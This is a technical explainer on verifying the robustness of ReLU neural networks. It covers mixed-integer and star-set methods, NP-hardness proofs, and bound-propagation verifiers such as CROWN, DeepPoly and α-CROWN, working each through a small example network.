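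Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not take part in 2026, but its developers still use it for research. It combines case splits with computed limits on every neuron. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) extended it to record conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states shown to be impossible, and reuse them in later queries. A smaller ball around the same input lies inside the larger one, so a conflict found at one radius also holds at every smaller radius. Reusing conflicts made searches for the maximal safe radius, which try one ε after another, up to 1.9 times faster.

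### The mixed-integer encoding

Case splits are also the core of mixed-integer programming, a form of linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input z and output h needs one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1. Suppose that z is known to lie between a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero. Tjeng and colleagues then describe the ReLU exactly with four inequalities:

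h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then ensures that z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then ensures that z ≤ 0. The variable a therefore selects whether the neuron is active or inactive. A stable neuron, whose input cannot change sign within the ball, doesn't need this variable because a single equation describes it.

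In the worked network at ε = 1, both ReLU inputs lie between −2 and 2. The constraints for the first neuron are

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ 2·a1, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − a1),

and those for the second use x1 − x2, h2 and a2 in the same way. The solver minimises the margin 2.5 − h1 − h2 with both inputs between −1 and 1. It usually starts by letting the switches take fractional values. With a1 = a2 = 0.75 and the input (1, 0), it can then make h1 and h2 both equal to 1.5, which the real network never does. The margin would be −0.5, so nothing is proved yet. The solver therefore fixes a1 to 0 and then to 1, and in the second case it fixes a2 as well. In each of the three resulting cases h1 + h2 is at most 2, so the smallest margin is 0.5 and no counterexample exists. At ε = 1.3 the limits become −2.6 and 2.6, and the smallest margin is −0.1. Every point on the right-hand edge of the square has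 this margin, and the solver returns one of them, such as x = (1.3, 0).

The encoding works much better when l and u are close to the true limits. Tjeng and colleagues first compute l and u with interval arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, then solve linear programs to tighten them only for neurons that still appear unstable. They also restrict the input to the perturbation ball from the start, instead of letting each pixel take any legal value. For a digit classifier at ε = 0.1, removing this restriction raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds and the average number of cases the solver examined from about 2 to 650.

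With these improvements, their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial examples to pictures of digits. It also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues had poor results with Gurobi, but under different conditions. In a small ball around an image, most ReLUs are stable, so the solver has few switches to set. The number of unstable neurons therefore predicts query time better than the total number of neurons does. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

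### Star sets

Instead of searching for a counterexample, a verifier can compute every output that the network can produce on the ball and check whether any of them is wrong. This is exact reachability analysis. It needs a way to store sets that stays simple as they pass through the layers, and many tools use star sets. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, define a star by a centre c, a list of basis vectors v1, …, vm, and a set P of allowed coefficients, which linear inequalities describe. The star contains all points

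c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where (α1, …, αm) is in P.

For a linear layer, the algorithm multiplies the centre and the basis vectors by the weight matrix and leaves P unchanged. Cutting the star with a linear inequality only adds one condition to P. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool of the same name, says the advantage of stars over ordinary polyhedra is that these two operations are easy. At a ReLU, the algorithm cuts the star where the neuron's input is zero. It sets that coordinate to zero in the negative part and leaves the positive part unchanged. A star entirely on one side needs no cut.

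In the worked network, the input square is a star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −ε and ε. The coefficients α1 and α2 are simply the inputs x1 and x2. After the first linear layer the basis vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the star contains the points (α1 + α2, α1 − α2). Two cuts produce four stars, one for each combination of ReLU states:

| h1 | h2 | Resulting set of points (h1, h2) |
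|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | the single point (0, 0) |
| active | inactive | the segment from (0, 0) to (2ε, 0) |
| inactive | active | the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2ε) |
| active | active | the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2ε, 0) and (0, 2ε) |

The score of class B therefore takes exactly the values from 0 to 2ε. At ε = 1 its maximum is 2, which is below 2.5. At ε = 1.3 its maximum is 2.6, so counterexamples exist. Adding the condition h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5 to each star gives every counterexample, whereas a search-based solver would have stopped at the first one it found. In the last star, for instance, the condition becomes 2·α1 ≥ 2.5, which selects the inputs with x1 ≥ 1.25.

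Exact star analysis was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). But the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron, and *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) puts the worst case for a single ReLU layer with N inputs at about 2ᴺ stars. For larger networks, the same tools can keep one slightly oversized star instead of splitting, but the analysis is then no longer complete.

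### Why the problem is NP-complete

Reluplex, mixed-integer solvers and star sets all take exponential time in the worst case, and the theory of NP-completeness gives a reason to expect this of any exact method. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it quickly. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all, and nobody has found one. In verification, "yes" means that a counterexample exists. Proving robustness is the complementary problem, where "yes" means that no counterexample exists, so a fast algorithm for either problem would solve both.

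The usual way to show that a problem is this hard is to translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give a translation that needs only one hidden layer. Take a formula with the single clause

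X1 or X2 or not X3.

The corresponding network has three inputs, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Class A always scores 1.5, and class B scores

|x1 − ½| + |x2 − ½| + |x3 − ½| − ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2).

Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), so the network has seven ReLUs. The input is (½, ½, ½) and ε is ½ in the L∞ norm, so each input value can range from 0 to 1.

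The absolute values rule out anything between true and false. Each is at most ½, and it equals ½ only if its input is exactly 0 or 1. The last term is a penalty for a false clause. At inputs of 0 and 1, the clause is false only when X1 and X2 are false and X3 is true, and only then is x3 − x1 − x2 positive. Class B can therefore tie with class A only at an input that represents a satisfying choice:

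| Input | Meaning | Absolute values | Penalty | Score of B | Margin of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | clause true | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0, a counterexample |
| (0, 0, 1) | clause false | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | not a choice of true or false | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | centre of the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

A formula with n variables and m clauses needs one penalty per clause, 2n + m ReLUs in total, and a score of n/2 for class A. The network is robust exactly when no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

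The NP-completeness proof that Katz and colleagues published with Reluplex contained two errors, which Sälzer and Lange first corrected in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). The first was in the part of the network that should restrict the inputs to true and false. Katz and colleagues computed ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) for a very small number δ and required the result to lie between 0 and δ. Every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including ½, where the result is 0, although they believed that only values near 0 or 1 would. This makes the translation useless, because setting all inputs to ½ gives each clause a total of 1.5, which is enough to count as true even if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues repaired this part in a later version of their article.

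The second error was in the proof of membership in NP, which relied on guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. This is quick only if the counterexample can be written with reasonably few digits, which the proof did not show. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU. This leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly and which, by a standard theorem, has a solution of moderate length if it has any. Their argument also shows that verification takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

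Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if weights and biases are limited to three values, namely zero, one fixed negative number and one fixed positive number. NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless P = NP, but it does not predict how long any particular network will take. The hard examples are networks built to represent logical formulas, and a trained network may be far easier to verify, as the ACAS Xu results show.

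### Approximate answers and few inputs

Even approximate answers are hard to compute in general. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that estimating a ReLU network's largest output to within any fixed factor, even a factor of a million, is NP-hard. This is because such an estimate is enough to tell whether the maximum is zero or positive, which is already hard to decide. Unless P = NP, fast verifiers that compute only bounds must therefore give very poor ones on some networks.

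Having few inputs helps more. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, and the network is linear within each region. The worked network's two neurons divide the plane into four regions. A thousand neurons in one hidden layer could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of states, but a thousand lines divide a plane into at most 500,501 regions, so a computer could check them all. In general, a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons each has on the order of n^(k·d) regions. For fixed d and k, the time to check them grows only polynomially with n.

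The exponent makes this impractical for all but the smallest cases. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, but with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, with a running time that might be, for example, 2ᵈ multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with a single hidden layer, which is strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable. They translate a version of the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to each other, into a question about a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would therefore give one for the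 clique problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

Depth is a separate source of difficulty. Froese and colleagues show that if the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether a network's output can be positive is NP-hard even with one input.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical algorithm that uses low input dimension. One part of the solver proposes ReLU states, and another checks whether any input produces them. If none does, the solver looks for a small subset of those states that conflict and excludes every other proposal containing it. The paper proves that the size of these conflicts depends on the number of inputs, not the number of neurons. The number of rounds is therefore polynomial for shallow networks with a fixed number of inputs, although each round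 still includes a combinatorial search for the next proposal.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness leaves open how slow an exact verifier has to be. To get more precise limits, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(c·n) time on formulas with n variables. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute it. Anthropic describes its result in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from polynomial factors, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is 2 to a power proportional to n·log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so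 the hypothesis is false, but the running time is still far from polynomial.

The proofs of NP-completeness by Katz and colleagues and by Sälzer and Lange do not use the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues did use it for some of their results, in a version of their paper dated 3 September 2026, less than eight weeks before the refutation. They had concluded that checking all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method. The table separates their claims by what each one assumes:

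| Result | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a counterexample is NP-complete | none | stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm estimates the maximum output within a fixed factor | P ≠ NP | unchanged |
| Verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d | no fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques | unchanged |
| At constant depth, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d | ETH | loses its support |
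| With a constant number of inputs, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to the number of layers | ETH | loses its support |

Froese and colleagues' similar lower bounds for computing a network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how quickly its output can change, are also no longer supported. Neither is an argument based on the 3-SAT translation. Because that translation needs so few ReLUs, ETH would have implied that the worst-case time for verification is exponential in the number of ReLUs.

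A lower bound that has lost its support may still be true. A method faster than checking all regions may exist, but nobody has presented one. The related clique problem gives little reason to expect one soon. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) that no known algorithm for finding large cliques is significantly faster than trying every group. P versus NP also remains open.

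The new algorithms do not speed up verification either. The translation above turns 3-SAT into verification, but using these algorithms to verify a network would require translating verification into 3-SAT. That means writing out the arithmetic bit by bit, which adds so many variables that it can easily cancel out such a small gain. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method of practical SAT solvers, which record failed combinations much as Marabou does.

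## How can bounds prove robustness without an exhaustive search?

Incomplete verifiers avoid exponential running times by replacing the exact set of outputs with a larger, simpler one. They start with the perturbation ball or a simple shape around it. For each layer, they then compute a new shape that contains everything the layer can output, without splitting any ReLU into cases. Finally, they check whether the margin is positive throughout the last shape.

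This technique is called abstract interpretation, and Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 to analyse ordinary programs. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. An abstract element is a finite description of an infinite set of points, such as a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. An abstract transformer turns a description of a layer's inputs into a description of its outputs. If every transformer covers all the outputs its layer can produce, the whole analysis is sound. The kinds of abstract element that work for ordinary programs suit networks poorly, because networks have many nonlinear steps and usually no loops. Researchers have therefore developed elements and transformers specifically for networks.

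### Intervals

The simplest description gives each neuron a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If W⁺ contains the positive weights of a layer and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, the limits after the layer are

lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
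upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the worked network at ε = 1, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 then lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. Their sum is at most 4, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. A negative lower bound does not prove robustness, although the true minimum margin is 0.5. For a general ε, the bound on the sum is 4ε, so interval arithmetic proves robustness only for ε below 0.625, half the true radius.

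The limits on each hidden neuron are exact, but the verifier introduces an error when it adds them. On the input square, h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so they cannot both be 2 at once. The intervals allow this combination because they do not record that the two neurons share an input. The pairs (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) that the network can produce fill a diamond, but the intervals allow every pair in the square around it, which has twice the area.

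Bounding the margin between two scores directly gives a tighter result than bounding each score separately. The University of Pennsylvania lecture has an example with the same first layer, x1 between 0 and 0.6, and x2 between 0.1 and 0.7. The scores of its two classes are h1 + h2 + 0.5 and 2·h1 − h2 − 1. Interval arithmetic puts the first score between 0.6 and 2.3 and the second between −1.3 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails, although the first class always scores higher. Subtracting the second score from the first before inserting any numbers gives a margin of 1.5 − h1 + 2·h2. Since h1 is at most 1.3 and h2 is at least 0, the margin is at least 0.2, which proves that the first class always scores higher. Verifiers commonly do this by merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights. Bounding the margin directly doesn't help in the worked network, where class A's score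 is constant.

Interval bounds are often too loose for networks that nobody trained with them in mind, but their speed makes them useful during training.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes all the neurons in a layer with a shared list of symbols e1, e2, …, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Each neuron is a constant plus a weighted sum of these symbols:

z = c + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + …

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied zonotopes to neural networks. A zonotope is a star set in which every coefficient ranges freely between −1 and 1. Each neuron's value is written as a constant plus a weighted sum of these coefficients. Neurons that depend on the same input share a coefficient, so the zonotope records how their values vary together. Linear layers are easy to handle because a weighted sum of such expressions has the same form.

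A ReLU needs an approximation if its input can be negative or positive. The verifier DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol to cover the gap between them:

h = λz + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

In the worked network at ε = 1, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. With l = −2 and u = 2, λ and μ are both ½, so

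h1 = ½(e1 + e2) + ½ + ½·e3
h2 = ½(e1 − e2) + ½ + ½·e4

The e2 terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1 + e1 + ½·e3 + ½·e4. Its largest possible value is 3, compared with 4 for intervals. The margin is therefore at least −0.5, which is still too low to prove robustness, but the provable radius rises to 2.5/3, or about 0.833.

This description gives a lower bound of −1 for h1 + h2, although the true sum is never negative. Intervals give the exact minimum of 0. Neither description is always tighter, so a verifier can get better bounds by computing both and keeping the tighter limit for each neuron.

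DeepZ also worked on fairly large networks. On one with 88,500 hidden neurons, it reached a verification accuracy of 97% at ε = 0.1 in the L∞ norm, taking 133 seconds on average.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Another way to record how neurons vary together is to bound each neuron's output below by one linear function and above by another. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced another, DeepPoly. The two are essentially the same analysis for ReLU networks.

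Only unstable neurons, with l < 0 < u, need an approximation. The upper line follows from the shape of the ReLU. The graph is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never passes below the graph between them. At the ends of the interval the graph passes through (l, 0) and (u, u). The line through these points rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is u/(u − l), which gives

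h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

This is the lowest valid upper line at every point of the interval. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at the left endpoint l and at least u at the right endpoint u, so it lies on or above this one everywhere in between.

Below the ReLU there is a choice, because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph:

h ≥ a·z, with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1

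The verifier then works backwards from the margin and delays inserting numbers for as long as possible. In the worked network at ε = 1, the upper lines are h1 ≤ ½(x1 + x2) + 1 and h2 ≤ ½(x1 − x2) + 1. Writing z1 and z2 for the inputs to the two ReLUs, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the margin, 2.5 − h1 − h2.
2. Both hidden neurons have negative coefficients, so replace them with their upper lines. The margin is at least 0.5 − ½·z1 − ½·z2.
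3. Replace z1 with x1 + x2 and z2 with x1 − x2. The x2 terms cancel, leaving 0.5 − x1.
4. Find the minimum over the ball, which is −0.5 at x1 = 1.

In terms of the score of class B, this shows that h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

If the verifier inserted the largest values of z1 and z2 after step 2, it would get 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5, the same as with intervals. The whole improvement comes from going one layer further back before using any limits, which lets the opposite effects of x2 cancel. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer until only the inputs remain. At each ReLU, it uses the upper line if the coefficient is negative and the lower line if it is positive.

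The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, but their upper lines give 1.5. This overestimates the score of class B by a total of 1, which is the difference between the bound of −0.5 and the true minimum of 0.5. A mixed-integer solver starts from the same −0.5 if it allows fractional switches. Splitting cases can remove this error, which is unavoidable for bounds that treat each neuron separately.

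| Method | Highest score of B at ε = 1 | Lower bound on the margin | Provable radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Linear bounds (CROWN, DeepPoly) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Exact analysis | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Step 4 also has a simple formula for other norms. Zhang and colleagues show that the minimum of a linear function w·x + b over an Lp ball around x0 is

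w·x0 + b − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the L∞ ball, ‖w‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the L2 norm, the inputs to the worked network's ReLUs range only from −1.414ε to 1.414ε, because x1 and x2 can't both reach ε. The upper lines are then closer to the ReLU, and the provable radius is 1.036. In the L1 norm, the provable radius is 1.25, which is the true radius in all three norms. The error therefore depends on the shape of the ball as well as on the network.

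The same method works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. If the curve bends only one way within the interval, one bounding line is a tangent and the other joins the ends of the curve. If the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, each line passes through one end and is tangent to the curve at another point, which a binary search finds.

### Choosing the lower slopes

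CROWN chooses the slope a that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is (a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2. This area changes linearly with a, so it is smallest at a = 0 or a = 1. CROWN uses a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and a = 0 otherwise.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always used a lower line parallel to the upper one, as DeepZ does. Zhang and colleagues compared the two choices on 100 test images, each with one randomly chosen rival class. The table gives average provable L∞ radii and times per image on one processor core:

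| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

CROWN increased the certified radius by 21% on digits and 26% on CIFAR-10, but the certificates were still weak. A radius of 0.00169 is less than half of one 8-bit brightness level, so a ball of that size contains no other 8-bit image.

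The slope with the smallest area isn't always the best one for proving a given property. Suppose the worked network had a third class, C, with a constant score of −0.5, and we wanted to prove that class B beats it at ε = 1. The margin h1 + h2 + 0.5 has positive coefficients, so the verifier now uses the lower lines. Here u equals |l|, so all slopes give the same area, and CROWN's rule picks 1. The bound is then 2·x1 + 0.5, which can be as low as −1.5. With slopes of 0, the bound is 0.5, which is exact and proves the property.

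Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as adjustable parameters, one for each unstable neuron. Their method is now known as α-CROWN. The bound is valid for every choice of slopes from 0 to 1, so the verifier is free to search for the best ones:

maximise over α the minimum over x in the ball of L(x, α),

where L is the linear lower bound that backward substitution produces. The formula for the norm ball solves the inner problem immediately. For the outer problem, α-CROWN adjusts the slopes in small steps that raise the bound, using the same projected gradient method as the PGD attack and keeping every slope between 0 and 1. The search may stop before it reaches the best slopes, but this doesn't affect soundness.

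If the limits l and u on the hidden neurons are fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as a linear program that combines the upper line with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z for every unstable neuron. But backward substitution also computes l and u, so in a deep network they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. A better slope in an early layer can narrow a later neuron's interval or show that the neuron is stable. α-CROWN can tune the slopes for their effect on l and u as well as their direct effect on the final bound, which a linear program can't do because it would have to multiply variables together. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the tuned bound started well below the linear program's and soon rose above it. Solving a new linear program with the improved limits raised the bound slightly further.

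In the worked network, tuning the slopes can't improve the original bound of −0.5 or the provable radius of 0.833. Both hidden neurons have negative coefficients in the margin of A over B, so the calculation uses only their upper lines, which have no free slope. The limits −2 and 2 are already exact because they come directly from the inputs.

### What the bounds cost

Interval arithmetic takes about as long as running the network twice. Computing linear bounds takes much longer because the verifier needs limits on the inputs to each hidden layer's ReLUs before it can bound the ReLUs with lines. To get these limits, it treats the layer as the output and runs a separate backward pass from there to the network's input. With n neurons per layer, each step of a pass multiplies two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications. A pass from layer k takes about k steps, so the total over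 m layers is about m²n³/2. Zhang and colleagues therefore give CROWN's time complexity as O(m²n³). Zonotopes have a similar worst case because every unstable neuron adds a symbol that the verifier must track through all later layers.

| Method | Growth in cost | Multiplications for 10 layers of 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network once | m·n² | 10 million |
| Intervals | m·n² | 20 million |
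| Zonotopes | m²·n³ at worst | up to about 50 billion |
| Linear bounds, one side | m²·n³ | about 50 billion |
| α-CROWN, 20 rounds | 20·m²·n³ | about 1 trillion, plus the gradients |

These counts are for a network in which every layer is fully connected and every neuron is unstable. In practice, verifiers run interval arithmetic first and skip the backward passes for neurons it proves stable and for the first hidden layer, where intervals are exact if the ball is a box. A variant called CROWN-IBP uses intervals for all hidden layers and runs only the final backward pass. This takes much less computation but usually gives looser bounds. CROWN-IBP makes no difference in the worked network, which has only one hidden layer.

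A graphics processor (GPU) can handle even 50 billion multiplications quickly, since it can perform trillions of operations per second if they can run in parallel. Bound propagation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs also perform when training networks, and it can process many inputs at once. Linear programming suits GPUs less well; the simplex method, for instance, works in steps that each depend on the one before. According to Xu and colleagues, tuning the slopes on a GPU can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

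### auto_LiRPA, Luna and Scepter

Researchers first programmed linear bounds by hand for specific kinds of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a Python library that derives them automatically. It treats a network as a graph of basic operations, each with its own bounding rule, and combines the rules along the graph, so it can handle branching networks as well as simple chains of layers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions, both use auto_LiRPA to compute bounds.

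*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a C++ version of α-CROWN that verifiers written in C++ can use without starting Python. α-CROWN tunes its slopes to improve only the final bound, so a tuning step can loosen the limits on some hidden neurons, and the error can then spread to later layers. While tuning, Luna keeps the tightest limits it has found for every hidden neuron.

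A comparison of Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 competition gave each tool 20 rounds of tuning and five minutes per problem. On ordinary processors, Luna finished computing bounds for 1,974 of 2,004 problems, and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five benchmarks, equal on four and looser by less than 0.3% on two. The largest improvement was on LinearizeNN, a set of networks that approximate controllers, where the average distance between the lower and upper bounds was 10% smaller.

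Luna was faster than auto_LiRPA on all 11 benchmarks, partly because it starts in 0.5 seconds, while auto_LiRPA takes about 4.8. On nine of the benchmarks, Luna saved between one and six seconds per problem, which the faster start could largely explain. The gain was clearer on the networks that classify CIFAR-100 photographs, where Luna averaged 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA averaged 137. With a GPU, both tools finished every problem, and Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times faster, depending on the benchmark.

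In November 2026, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, removed a different source of delay. Most coefficients in a backward pass are zero or repeat each other, especially in convolutional networks, where each neuron reads only a small window of the previous layer. Existing tools save work by storing only the coefficients they need, but they have to locate them again during every run. The CPU does this between matrix multiplications while the GPU sits idle. Because the pattern depends only on the network's architecture, their program, Scepter, works it out once and generates code for that architecture, which it can reuse for every later input. The bounds are unchanged apart from rounding.

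In tests on 44 networks, Scepter computed DeepPoly bounds on a GPU an average of 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA and 6.6 times faster than GPUPoly, an earlier GPU program. Its advantage over auto_LiRPA shrank with network size, from 8.5 times faster below 10,000 neurons to 2.9 times faster between 10,000 and 100,000, and twice as fast between 100,000 and a million. This is probably because arithmetic takes up more of the running time in large networks, so removing the waiting saves less.

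For the largest networks, memory matters more than speed. A backward pass can produce very large tables of coefficients, and Scepter processes groups of neurons separately so that it can delete each table sooner. Scepter computed DeepPoly bounds for two image classifiers, ResNet50 with 2.9 million neurons and VGG-16 with 13.6 million. No other DeepPoly program completed a network larger than 968,000 neurons.

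Scepter's speed also helps when a single pass gives bounds that are too loose and the verifier divides the input region into smaller parts. The network's architecture is the same for every part, so the same generated code works for all of them. In a test on a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone, with a limit of 25 seconds per property, this procedure proved 68 properties with Scepter that timed out with auto_LiRPA.

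## Why do bounds stall, and how does branching finish the proof?

CROWN and DeepPoly compute a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin of the worked network at ε = 1, where the true minimum is 0.5. To finish the proof, a verifier must either use a more precise description of the ReLUs or split the problem into cases.

### The convex relaxation barrier

For an unstable neuron, CROWN's upper line and the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z enclose a triangle, which is the tightest convex description of how the output h depends on the input z. Using this triangle for every unstable neuron turns minimising the margin into a linear program. A verifier can find the tightest l and u similarly by solving two linear programs for each hidden neuron, layer by layer.

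Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately as a function of z can give a better bound than this linear program. The limit applies to intervals, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, and to methods that work on the dual problem, in which a solver looks for the best multipliers on the constraints instead of the worst input. α-CROWN can't beat this linear program either, though it can beat one that uses looser values of l and u.

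In the worked network at ε = 1, both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU's graph includes (−2, 0) and (2, 2). A convex set containing both points also contains the line segment between them, which passes through (1, 1.5). Every convex description of the ReLU must therefore allow an output of 1.5 for an input of 1. Both ReLUs receive 1 at the network input (1, 0), so no method that relies on such descriptions can rule out a margin of −0.5.

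To see how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed it for trained networks. Solving a linear program for every neuron took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives their results, restated as shares of test images, for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver is Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer method with a one-hour time limit, and the fast method belongs to the same family as CROWN.

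| Training | ε | Withstood PGD | Proved by exact solver | Proved by best linear program | Proved by fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against PGD attacks | 0.03 | 95.83% | 94.22% | 89.96% | 86.60% |
| Against PGD attacks | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| For provable bounds | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

In the second row, the best linear program verified about ten more images per hundred than the fast method, but the exact solver verified another 27. The gap almost disappears in the last row because training had made the relaxation accurate on that network.

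Salman and colleagues also measured radii on ten images from each of two datasets. For digit classifiers with ordinary or PGD training, the provable radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful PGD perturbation. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. These ratios somewhat overstate the relaxation's error if PGD missed closer adversarial examples.

### Constraints on several neurons

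Relaxing each neuron separately ignores the inputs that neurons share. In the worked network, the two ReLU inputs satisfy

|z1| + |z2| = |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| = 2·max(|x1|, |x2|),

which is at most 2 when ε = 1. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Adding this one inequality to the linear program raises the bound on the margin from −0.5 to 0.5, which is exact. For a general ε the inequality is h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε, and the provable radius becomes 1.25, the true value.

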